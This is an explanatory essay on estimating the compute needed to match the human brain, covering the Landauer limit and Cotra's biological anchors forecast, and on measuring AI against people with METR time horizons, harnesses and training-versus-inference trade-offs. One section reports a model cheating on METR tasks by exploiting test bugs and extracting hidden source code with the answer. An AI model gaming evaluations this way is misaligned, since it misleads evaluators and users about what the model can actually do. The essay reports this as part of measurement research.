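A more detailed model doesn't automatically meet a finer specification. Beniaguev and colleagues' network imitates a simulated neuron to within a fraction of a millivolt, but nobody has shown that 10¹¹ such networks, wired together, would behave like a person. Small errors in each cell could combine, and the simulation that the network imitates omits learning. The inequality helps only if the model does what the brain does, and adding detail is only one way to attempt that.

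The greatest difficulty is that the higher a compute estimate is, the more likely it is to be sufficient, but the less useful it is. At 10⁴³ FLOP/s, a computer could track individual molecules in the brain, and hardly anyone would doubt that this is enough for every task. But forecasters can do almost nothing with that figure, because no foreseeable computer could reach it. Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is useful, but it is enough only if a model that leaves out nearly all of the brain's chemistry can still do what the brain does. Experiments might show whether it can. His approach is progress because it defines the number to be estimated, though its value is still very uncertain.

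Even with a correct compute budget for the whole brain, we would know little about how much less compute might be enough. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough for everything the brain does, the minimum for reviewing a scientific paper could be close to that or a million times lower.

### The Landauer limit

Physics offers an upper bound that seems not to depend on any level of detail. *Landauer's principle* says that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat. To erase a bit is to reset something that could have been in either of two states to one fixed state. This halves the number of states it could be in, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to make up the difference by absorbing heat. The minimum is *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, that is:

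1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.69 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit

The brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most:

20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits a second

Sandberg made this calculation in 2016 and got 1.6 × 10²². He used 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, less than half the formula's value at body temperature, but the difference hardly matters here.

The result is a limit of 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures per second, which is not the same as 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. An ordinary chip that adds two 32-bit numbers and keeps only the answer starts with 64 bits and ends with 32, so it erases about 32 bits. If every FLOP had to erase that many, the limit would be about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. In principle, though, a machine could keep enough of its inputs to run each step backwards, and it would then not have to erase anything. Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy for such a calculation, so there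 is no fixed number of erasures per FLOP.

The conversion fails more seriously when a computer simulates a physical process. A pendulum swinging without friction erases no information, yet a computer needs FLOP to predict where it will be. The same is true of much of the motion of molecules in a cell. This is why Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of 10⁴³ FLOP/s for simulating the brain at the level of single molecules can be more than 10²¹ times the Landauer limit without breaking any law of physics.

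Turning the limit into a bound on FLOP/s requires assuming that the brain gets at most about one FLOP's worth of useful work from each bit it erases. Carlsmith doesn't consider the limit method airtight, but he thinks matching the brain is unlikely to take more compute than the method suggests. He thinks this partly because several experts were quite confident of it, and partly because of related arguments, not all of which depend on Landauer's principle.

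Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that synapses and nerve cells use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the thermodynamic minimum energy for the information they handle. If that held for the whole brain, the limit of 7 × 10²¹ bits a second would fall to between 7 × 10¹³ and 7 × 10¹⁶. This is close to Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP a second, but the match may be a coincidence because bits and FLOP measure different things.

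## From brain compute to a forecast date

Turning an estimate of the brain's compute into a forecast requires several further assumptions, which Cotra (2020) sets out in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI is *transformative AI*, AI that would raise economic growth from about 3% a year to roughly 30%. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, and then the year in which someone could afford it. According to the blogger Scott Alexander's summary, *Biological Anchors* (2022), she estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

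Estimating training compute partly answers John McCarthy's old view that software is the bottleneck. As Carlsmith points out, training turns compute and data into software that nobody knows how to write by hand. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, notes in its guide to the report that the approach still treats compute as a key bottleneck.

### From a brain to a training run

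Cotra's central estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Carlsmith gives the same figure as his median for running one particular type of brain model, so her forecast depends on that model's level of detail.

She then multiplies by ten, because she expects the network designs of 2020 to be somewhat less efficient than the brain. Paul Christiano had briefly compared human inventions with their natural counterparts and found that the inventions tend to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy. With the factor of ten, a transformative model would need about 10¹⁶ FLOP for each *subjective second*, the amount of running that corresponds to one second of a person's experience.

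Cotra next estimated the number of *parameters*, the numbers in a network that training adjusts. Typical networks did 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they ran, and she thought 0.1 to 10 runs a second would be enough. For comparison, the average synapse carries a signal 0.1 to 2 times a second, and people read about four words a second and react to events in about a quarter of a second. The ranges for FLOP per parameter and runs per second allow 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters, and she settled on a central value of about 3 × 10¹⁴.

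Larger networks need more training data. From trends in existing networks, she estimated that the number of data points grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.8. The training compute is then:

training compute = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^0.8

*F* is the FLOP per subjective second and *P* is the number of parameters. *K* is a constant, which she puts at 1,700 in a worked example. *H* is the *effective horizon length*, the number of subjective seconds the model has to run before anyone can tell whether it did well or badly.

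Under the formula, a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points. If each lasts 32 seconds, the model needs 2 × 10¹⁶ subjective seconds of experience, or more than 600 million years, and training takes about 2 × 10³² FLOP. Cotra's median for this case is about 10³¹ FLOP, which she calculated from probability distributions instead of single central values.

### The length of the horizon

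Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty, and considered everything from one second to several years plausible.

A network that predicts the next word of a text can be scored immediately after each prediction, so its horizon can be about a second. She thought networks trained this way could do, or greatly speed up, more than 5% of paid work. Her examples include customer service calls, routine programming and booking appointments.

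The argument for a long horizon starts from how quickly people learn. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained on about as much text as a person could read in 3,000 years, but was much less useful than a person in almost any job involving language. Cotra thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. She also thought engineers were unlikely to design such a learning method by hand, so they would have to train a model to be good at learning. Natural selection did something similar for animals, with feedback over lifetimes of months or years.

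She also gave several reasons why the horizon might be shorter. People can reward behaviour that they expect to be useful later, as parents do with homework. Engineers can train a model on short steps of reasoning and chain them together. OpenAI's program for the video game *Dota* beat strong players with a horizon of about 2 minutes, though a game lasts about 20, because its excellent short-range tactics made up for mediocre strategy.

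A real task would mix skills with different horizons, and the average horizon depends heavily on the mixture. In one of Cotra's models, a fraction *q* of the data goes to skills with a one-second horizon, the same fraction of the remainder goes to skills with a ten-second horizon, and so on up to about 32 years. Lowering *q* from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the effective horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years, which multiplies the training compute by about 150,000.

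### Six anchors

Cotra divided the possible horizons into three ranges and treated each as a separate hypothesis. She added three other biological anchors and gave each hypothesis a probability.

| Anchor | What it uses | Median training compute | Weight | Effect of a tenfold higher human brain estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Human brain FLOP/s over 32 years | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% | × 10 |
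| Short-horizon network | Human brain FLOP/s, horizon about 32 seconds | 10³¹ FLOP | 20% | × 63 |
| Genome | Human brain FLOP/s, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ FLOP | 10% | × 10 |
| Medium-horizon network | Human brain FLOP/s, horizon about 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% | × 63 |
| Long-horizon network | Human brain FLOP/s, horizon about a year | 10³⁸ FLOP | 15% | × 63 |
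| Evolution | FLOP/s of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% | None directly |

The remaining 10% is for the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low.

The *lifetime anchor* multiplies 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by a billion seconds to get 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raised this about a thousandfold, partly because existing programs needed far more practice than people do. AlphaStar, DeepMind's *StarCraft* program, had trained for the equivalent of 10,000 human lifetimes. She then ruled out anything below the 10²³ FLOP used to train AlphaStar and partly discounted figures up to 10²⁷. If that little compute were enough, a company would probably have built transformative AI already. These adjustments raised the median to 10²⁸ FLOP.

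*Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* argues that this anchor deserves more weight. Cotra gave it low weight because of how much data current networks need, and a system that learned the way the brain does might not need as much. But nobody had built such a system, so it was reasonable for her to rely more on the networks that existed.

The *genome anchor* assumes a model with 750 million parameters, one for each byte in the human genome, because evolution searched through compact genomes instead of through every possible brain. Cotra tested the idea on a smaller problem, learning a new video game as quickly as a person. She estimated that training a network somewhat smaller than a mouse's brain, with a horizon of an hour, would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost $200 million. Under the genome anchor, training would cost only two or three million dollars. People had tried and failed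 to build models that learn games this quickly, which she took as substantial evidence against the anchor.

For the *evolution anchor*, she assumed that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode, a small worm such as *C. elegans*. With 10²¹ animals alive at a time, 10⁴ FLOP/s for each and 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution, the total is 10⁴¹ FLOP. This anchor doesn't use the human brain estimate, but it too depends on the level of detail modelled. If each animal instead took the 3 × 10⁸ FLOP/s that OpenWorm's neuron models require, the total would be 3 × 10⁴⁵ FLOP.

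Cotra thought there was a 90% chance that the evolution anchor's compute, or less, would be enough. AlphaStar's training used less compute than the nervous systems of all the animals counted in that anchor used in one second, and the first animals with neurons could not play *StarCraft*. She was less sure how to divide the 90% between the anchors, which she said depended on intuitions that differ from person to person.

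### From training compute to a year

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* lists three more inputs that the date depends on: the price of hardware, progress in algorithms, and how much a large organisation would spend on one training run. Cotra assumed that the compute a dollar buys would double every 2.5 years, and that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest run would reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every 2.5 years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's output.

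Other forecasters' inputs give very different dates. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 forecasters, some experts and some with strong forecasting records. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put the forecasters' predictions into Cotra's model. Their median for the most expensive run by 2025 was $35 million, and they expected spending to double only every 8.4 years after that. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* attributes much of the difference in dates to the price of hardware, and mentions that Cotra thought her price forecasts for after 2040 were fairly unreliable.

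### Moving the brain estimate

For the three neural-network anchors, the brain estimate affects training compute in two ways. If the estimate is ten times higher, the model needs ten times as much compute to run. It also has ten times as many parameters, which require 10^0.8, or about 6.3, times as much data. Training compute is therefore proportional to the brain estimate raised to the power 1.8.

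The table shows the effect of changing the brain estimate from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s while everything else stays the same. One column assumes that affordable compute, including the gains from better algorithms, grows fivefold every year. The other uses Cotra's assumptions for the period after spending reaches its ceiling. Spending can then grow only as fast as the economy, at 3% a year, and affordable compute grows by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9 a year.

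| Brain estimate | Source | Training compute | Delay at fivefold growth | Delay after the spending ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | Top of Carlsmith's range | + 3.6 orders of magnitude | 5 years | 13–15 years |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | The cheaper network that imitates a neuron | + 5.4 orders | 8 years | 19–23 years |
| 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s | The original network that imitates a neuron | + 11.3 orders | 16 years | 40–49 years |

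The last two rows differ only in which network imitates the same simulated neuron. A forecaster who used such networks to estimate the brain's compute would have had to bring the forecast forward by eight or nine years after someone found the one that needs less compute, even though we learned nothing from it about how hard it is to build AI.

Constant growth is a poor assumption over such periods. Spending can't outgrow the economy for long, and chip factories and power stations take years to build. Cotra capped the total gains from cheaper hardware and better algorithms, so 11 extra orders of magnitude of compute might never become affordable. Growth could instead speed up if AI systems helped to design chips and algorithms.

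Her overall forecast wouldn't move by exactly these amounts, because changing the brain estimate affects the anchors differently. With a brain estimate of 2 × 10²¹, the medium-horizon median would be nearly 10⁴⁶ FLOP. That is far above the evolution anchor's 10⁴¹, which she thought had a 90% chance of being enough. She would have to change her weights, unless she also raised the compute she assumed for a worm.

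### Averaging over facts and over specifications

Cotra's combined distribution for training compute covers more than 20 orders of magnitude. Some of that width comes from not knowing certain facts, such as how often the average neuron fires or how much data a network with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters would need for a given task.

Some of the distribution's width comes from specifications that nobody has chosen. For example, XOR takes four NAND gates, or one if an error in one row of the truth table is acceptable. If nobody has chosen between these specifications, we could give each a 50% probability, but the average of 2.5 gates would not be the right count for either. The probabilities make sense only if they express something unknown, such as which specification a customer will order.

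Cotra's averaging has a good defence. She forecasts a single event, AI that speeds up growth tenfold, and defines it independently of the anchors. The anchors are rival guesses about what that event requires, and it is normal to average rival guesses. On this view, the AI doesn't have to match a brain model's level of detail. Forecasters only have to ask which brain estimate best predicts the compute AI will need. That question has an answer, though they had no previous transformative AI to check it against.

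The defence works less well where the event is vague. Cotra describes two routes to tenfold growth: a system that can replace people in a wide range of jobs, and an automated scientist that speeds up research in other technologies. She also thought that many short-horizon models could each automate a small share of work. A reader who would call AI transformative once it did 5% of current work should put nearly all the weight on short horizons, because the long-horizon figures apply to a different event.

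Her own update shows how this can matter. In August 2022, she moved her median from about 2050 to 2040. One of her reasons was that she was now using a more specific and somewhat lower bar for transformative AI, centred on automating AI research. She had also changed her mind about a factual question, and now thought that training models to be good at learning might be unnecessary. The two medians alone don't show how much of the ten-year change came from each.

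The economist David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020. According to the forum post *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, he mainly criticised its "ecumenical" approach, in which every anchor gets a share of the probability. Bayesian statistics offers another way to combine two estimates if they are independent measurements of the same quantity. Suppose one estimate is 10³⁵ FLOP and the other is 10⁴¹, each with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. An equal mixture is centred on 10³⁸ with a standard deviation of about 4.2 orders. Treating them as independent measurements gives the same centre but a standard deviation of only 2.1 orders.

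Cotra's mixture is easier to defend here, because the anchors aren't independent. Five of the six use the same estimate of the human brain's compute, so an error in it would affect all five. But readers would learn more from a separate date for each anchor, since they could then discard any anchors that don't fit what they want to forecast.

### Do brains and AI systems use compute alike?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that brains and AI systems use computation differently, so we can infer little about how much one needs from how much the other uses. He compared the method to predicting that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, as the brain does, which nobody would expect.

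Yudkowsky's objection goes further than Cao's. Even if neuroscientists agreed on a specification and measured the brain's compute exactly, he would still ask why an AI system should need a similar amount. Cotra's factor of ten assumes that the two amounts are fairly close. The comparison with human inventions gives this assumption some loose support, but it covers artefacts that do very different jobs.

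Yudkowsky also cited Moravec as an earlier forecaster who had made the same mistake, though commenters on Yudkowsky's post thought this was unfair to Moravec. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec expected hardware comparable to a brain before 2010 in a $10 million supercomputer, and by 2030 in a $1,000 personal computer. A date for brain-equivalent hardware is therefore undefined without a stated budget.

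Another commenter questioned Cotra's unit. She measures the compute needed for transformative AI in FLOP used with 2020 algorithms, and treats later algorithms as making each FLOP worth more. But an algorithm's performance can plateau as it gets more compute. If 2020 algorithms plateau before reaching transformative AI, no amount of compute would be enough with them, so there would be no 2020 requirement for later algorithms to reduce. One reply was that new algorithms have tended to arrive in time to make use of new hardware, so progress looks smooth even though no single algorithm could have produced it. This is a reasonable description of the past, but it doesn't establish that some finite amount of compute would be enough with 2020 algorithms.

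Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy when Cotra wrote the report, makes a more modest case for it in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He acknowledges most of the specific weaknesses critics have pointed out to him, but still finds the method useful because it limits the range of plausible dates.

The biological evidence supports bounds better than it supports a single date. If evolution did produce human intelligence with 10⁴¹ FLOP of nervous activity, that is some reason to think a search of that size is sufficient. This holds even if AI systems use compute quite differently, provided that engineers could imitate evolution when nothing better worked. However, the bound leaves out the compute needed to simulate the animals' surroundings, and a higher estimate for each worm's nervous system would raise it.

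A very high bound also makes the date depend mostly on how fast affordable compute grows. Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, complained that the model mainly repackages the assumption that computers will keep getting cheaper, since with enough growth even as much computation as evolution performed becomes affordable.

### Why the date was probably too late

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander (2026) revisited the forecast and concluded that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. Most discussion now ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s. He relies largely on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who compared the forecast's inputs with Epoch AI's data. Crox was reviewing Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which added the possibility that AI speeds up AI research and moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

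Cotra and Davidson's largest error was in algorithms. They had expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, but Epoch AI's figure is 200%, which makes each FLOP about three times as useful every year. Companies also trained their models for longer, which neither forecast had included. Better algorithms, longer training, more spending and cheaper chips together made *effective compute*, which counts better algorithms as extra compute, grow by a factor of 10.7 a year, rather than the 3.6 Cotra and Davidson had expected.

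The forecast date depends heavily on how fast effective compute grows. The largest training runs of about 2020 used around 10²³ FLOP, and Cotra's medium-horizon median is 3 × 10³⁴. If effective compute grew by a factor of 3.6 a year, it would cover the gap in about 21 years, around 2041. At 10.7 a year, it would take 11 years, until about 2031, which is close to the 2030 that Crox got from Davidson's model with the new numbers. Cotra would have had to cut her brain estimate about a thousandfold to bring the date forward as much at the slower growth rate.

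Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from one study, in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown retrained image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 until each matched the performance of AlexNet, a 2012 network. The compute needed fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, since researchers can't directly optimise for a task that no system has done. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

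The rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the task chosen. It measures how quickly the compute needed for a fixed result falls, and Alexander reports that it varies by a factor of about ten between easy and hard tasks. Hernandez and Brown's figure is for matching AlexNet, which had become an easy task, so it could be accurate and still be the wrong figure to use for the most advanced systems.

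Cotra made this error despite her wide distribution, because nearly all of the width reflected uncertainty about how much compute transformative AI requires. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, objected that she had used single values for the price of compute and the efficiency of algorithms, and he expected the model to be overconfident as a result. She gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median.

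Alexander thinks the anchors themselves have held up well. He says that keeping only the human brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result, since the higher and lower anchors cancel out. He leaves open whether that was good judgement or luck. The evidence so far can't settle this, because Crox's comparison tested how fast compute and algorithms grew, and nobody will know how much training compute transformative AI requires until someone builds it. The corrected model now gives a date many people already expect, but that isn't an independent check on the brain estimate.

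It is also still unclear whether Cotra or Yudkowsky was right. Yudkowsky expected new methods to make Cotra's calculation irrelevant. Alexander thinks this has not happened, though in 2024 companies began to get better results by letting models compute for longer before answering. But Yudkowsky also argued that AI would arrive before 2050, either because existing methods succeeded quickly or because researchers found better ones, and his timing looks more accurate than Cotra's.

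### Forecasting without a brain estimate

Many forecasters now extrapolate from the abilities of AI systems, which was harder to do in 2020. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a system's *task horizon*, which is the time a skilled person needs to do the hardest tasks the system can manage. Other inputs are how much AI tools speed up programmers and how fast AI companies' revenue is growing. None of these requires an estimate of the brain's compute.

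Cotra's effective horizon is about how long feedback takes during training, which makes it different from a task horizon. Alexander treats the two as closely related, but Cotra recognised that a model that learned only from short examples might still manage long tasks.

According to Alexander, the AI Futures team guessed that AI would start to improve itself in earnest when its task horizon was between a few weeks and a few months. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months. Starting from one working day, a system would reach three weeks after about four doublings, or about a year and a half, and three months after about six, or a little over two years. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore changes the date by less than a year, while the choice between two networks that imitate the same neuron changed it by eight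 or nine years.

Even with the shorter range, the threshold is not well specified. Alexander warns that the tasks behind the published charts don't translate perfectly into real life, so a horizon of a few weeks in real work might correspond to a totally different number on the charts.

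## AI systems measured against people

AI systems now take many of the same tests as people, so we can ask how much compute a system needs to match people's performance on a given test. This avoids having to choose a level of detail, because only the answers matter. But a test leaves much of the specification open, and different choices about the rest have changed recent results by factors of ten or more.

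### Measuring difficulty in human time

The best-known comparison comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit whose paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the *time horizon*. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. The model's own working time doesn't count, and is usually several times shorter.

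METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent, meaning a model with tools such as the ability to run code, then attempts each task six times. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If a task takes people time *t* and the agent succeeds with probability *p*, the curve has the form:

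*p* ÷ (1 − *p*) = (*h* ÷ *t*)^*b*

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is 1, so success and failure are equally likely.

### Half the time or four times in five

The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success. On METR's original set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The two figures differ only in the required success rate, which changes the horizon by a factor of nearly 11.

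The chosen success rate also changes how much better one model looks than another. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was therefore more than twice as long as GPT-5's at 50%, but only 8% longer at 80%.

We can extend the curve for Claude Opus 4.5 to higher success rates. Its two horizons imply a *b* of about 0.58, which gives a horizon of about 7 minutes at 90% success and 7 seconds at 99%. The 99% figure is an extrapolation. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

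The relationship between how long a task takes people and how difficult it is for AI is also open to question. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty for AI. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A slight change in the required success rate can therefore greatly change a horizon in the 2-to-30-minute range, such as the 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

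The tolerance might change the effective compute needed by a factor of roughly 15. If horizons double every four months, an 11-fold increase takes about 14 months, and Crox reported that effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year. This estimate assumes that the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon and that effective compute drives both.

A success rate of 50% is ambiguous. One system might always solve half of the tasks and never solve the rest, while another solves every task on half of its attempts. Given ten attempts and a reliable way to recognise a correct answer, the first would still solve half the tasks and the second would solve 99.9% of them. Real models fall between these two cases. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

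### What counts as a success

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

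| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR normally counts these attempts as failures, but it doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

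The gap between the rows and the width of each interval are different problems. The horizon is undefined until someone specifies whether an exploit counts, and even then it is poorly known. For Claude Opus 4.6, the problem is mainly the width of the interval. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for the model was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66. The model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few tasks remained that could show where its abilities ended. Harder tasks would help with that, but they wouldn't settle whether exploits count.

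Counting exploits as failures makes sense if the question is whether a model can do a programmer's job, since an employer wants software that works, not software that merely passes a test. Someone worried about what a model could break into might count some of the same attempts as successes.

### Test tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with success criteria that a computer can check. Much paid work isn't like that, and METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. Horizons there also grew exponentially but differed in length. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

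In November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But on the main set of tasks, OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, could do work that takes a person about a week, according to a report by The Information relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

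The figures from inside OpenAI are much lower. The company's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates 80% horizons of about 9 minutes for research work at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The horizons he projects for METR's chart are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively, but he derives them from a general index of AI capability, not from direct measurements. Some of the gap may also arise because METR times people who are new to a project. Naam mentions estimates that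 a specialist could be up to ten times faster. If specialists are ten times faster, the messiness of real work would have to explain only a three- or fourfold gap.

### The software around the model

A *harness* is the software that presents a test to a model, passes on the model's actions, and determines what the model can remember between steps. On one recent test, the choice of harness mattered more than how much the model reasoned.

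The test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal, and reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from September 2026 under two harnesses. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories, using features that OpenAI built for its own models.

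| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra, with the adapter and no reasoning effort, beat its best score under the Standard harness by 34 percentage points. Astra also cost less to run this way. In the games it solved under both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens (the units of text that models read and write) with the adapter.

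Other models are affected too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar jump for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Strands Agents, which makes a harness, claims a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, against 30.16% on the leaderboard. TNW admits that its coverage set GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% without mentioning that Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

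ARC Prize now publishes both scores because both are useful. The Standard harness score compares models under the same conditions, while the adapter score shows what a customer could get from the model and its supporting software together. The adapter score is the better one for estimating the compute needed to match people on these games, because a good harness can be part of the system that plays them. The Standard harness score does not show that the games require a larger model.

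### Two systems with the same score

Even when the tasks, scoring, pass mark and harness are fixed, there is no single compute figure, because developers can use compute either to train a model or to run it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the term *test-time scaling* for using extra computation on a particular question after training, for example on several attempts, longer reasoning, search, or checking.

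Andy Jones measured the trade-off between training compute and the compute used during play in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021). He trained programs to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. The programs could search through possible continuations before each move. On a 9 × 9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute let him cut search compute about fifteenfold without losing playing strength, until the programs were doing almost no search.

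These round numbers, chosen to fit that rate, describe two hypothetical programs of equal strength. Program A takes 10¹⁶ FLOP to train and 1.5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per move. Program B takes 10¹⁷ FLOP to train and 10⁹ FLOP per move.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Running compute at one move a second | 1.5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s | 10⁹ FLOP/s |
| Training plus 1 million moves | 2.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP | 1.01 × 10¹⁷ FLOP |
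| Training plus 100 million moves | 1.51 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP |

A takes less compute to train and B takes less to run, so A uses less in total for fewer than about 6.4 million moves and B uses less beyond that. Either program's combination of training and running compute is enough to reach this playing strength, so there is no single amount of either that it requires.

In *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (2023), Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson examined several such methods for Epoch AI and found that developers could often cut training compute roughly tenfold by using ten to a hundred times more compute on each answer. The range of this tradeoff is wider when answers are easy to check, as with a program that can be tested, because a model can make many attempts and keep one that works.

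Elo ratings can show how much repeated attempts should help. In Elo, a rating system from chess, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Suppose one system makes ten independent attempts and keeps the best, while an identical system makes only one. Each of the 11 attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the first system wins with odds of ten to one. Using ten times the compute therefore raises its rating by exactly 400 points. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses this as a reference line for agents that work on one attempt for longer. An agent that gains less than 400 points from a tenfold increase in compute would have done better to start again several times, provided that something could pick out the best result.

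*Reasoning models*, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, have made running compute a much bigger part of AI performance. OpenAI released its first, o1, in 2024. Users can often choose how much reasoning to pay for, but more reasoning doesn't always increase the total cost. Under the Standard harness, Astra's bill for ARC-AGI-3 was lower at maximum effort than at low effort, perhaps because a model that plans better wastes fewer moves.

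In November 2026, OpenAI claimed that GPT-6.2 Sol scored within half a percentage point of GPT-6.2 Astra on a coding test at about a fifth of the cost per task. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that both models were at their maximum reasoning settings. If the claim holds up, models on sale on the same day can differ about fivefold in running cost for nearly the same score. Cost per task is only a loose guide to compute, though, because OpenAI sets its own prices and the figure excludes training compute.

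The trade-off between training compute and running compute complicates forecasts like Cotra's, which estimated running compute from the brain and derived training compute from that estimate. A developer willing to use more compute to run a system could use less to train it, and so reach the same ability earlier but with fewer copies of the system.

### Matching people at a given price

Human level could also be defined by comparing AI systems and people at equal spending. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person below that budget and less above it.

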